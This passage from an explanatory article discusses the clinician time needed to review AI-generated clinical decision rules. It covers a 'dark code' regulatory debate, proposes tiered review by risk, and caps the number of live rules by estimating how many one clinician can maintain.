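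But a readable rule is safer only if somebody reads it, and models can write rules much faster than clinicians can check them. Shen and colleagues' pipeline produced 2,793 functions. If three clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every function, the review would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* uses the term "dark code" for code that no human has read. It reports that many regulatory consultants think such code can't get clearance because nobody can trace it to its requirements. Innolitics, which sells help with clearance, thinks it can.

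Hospitals could review code more thoroughly when it could cause more harm. NHS England's focus groups widely supported this kind of tiered approach. A reminder to record a patient's height might need only automatic tests and a sample check, which would leave clinicians more time to review rules about drug doses.

Limiting the number of live rules would also help, since each one has to be reviewed and updated after release. If that takes two hours a year per rule, a clinician who spends one day a week on it can maintain about 180 rules, fewer than the 201 alerts that Brigham and Women's Hospital had in use.
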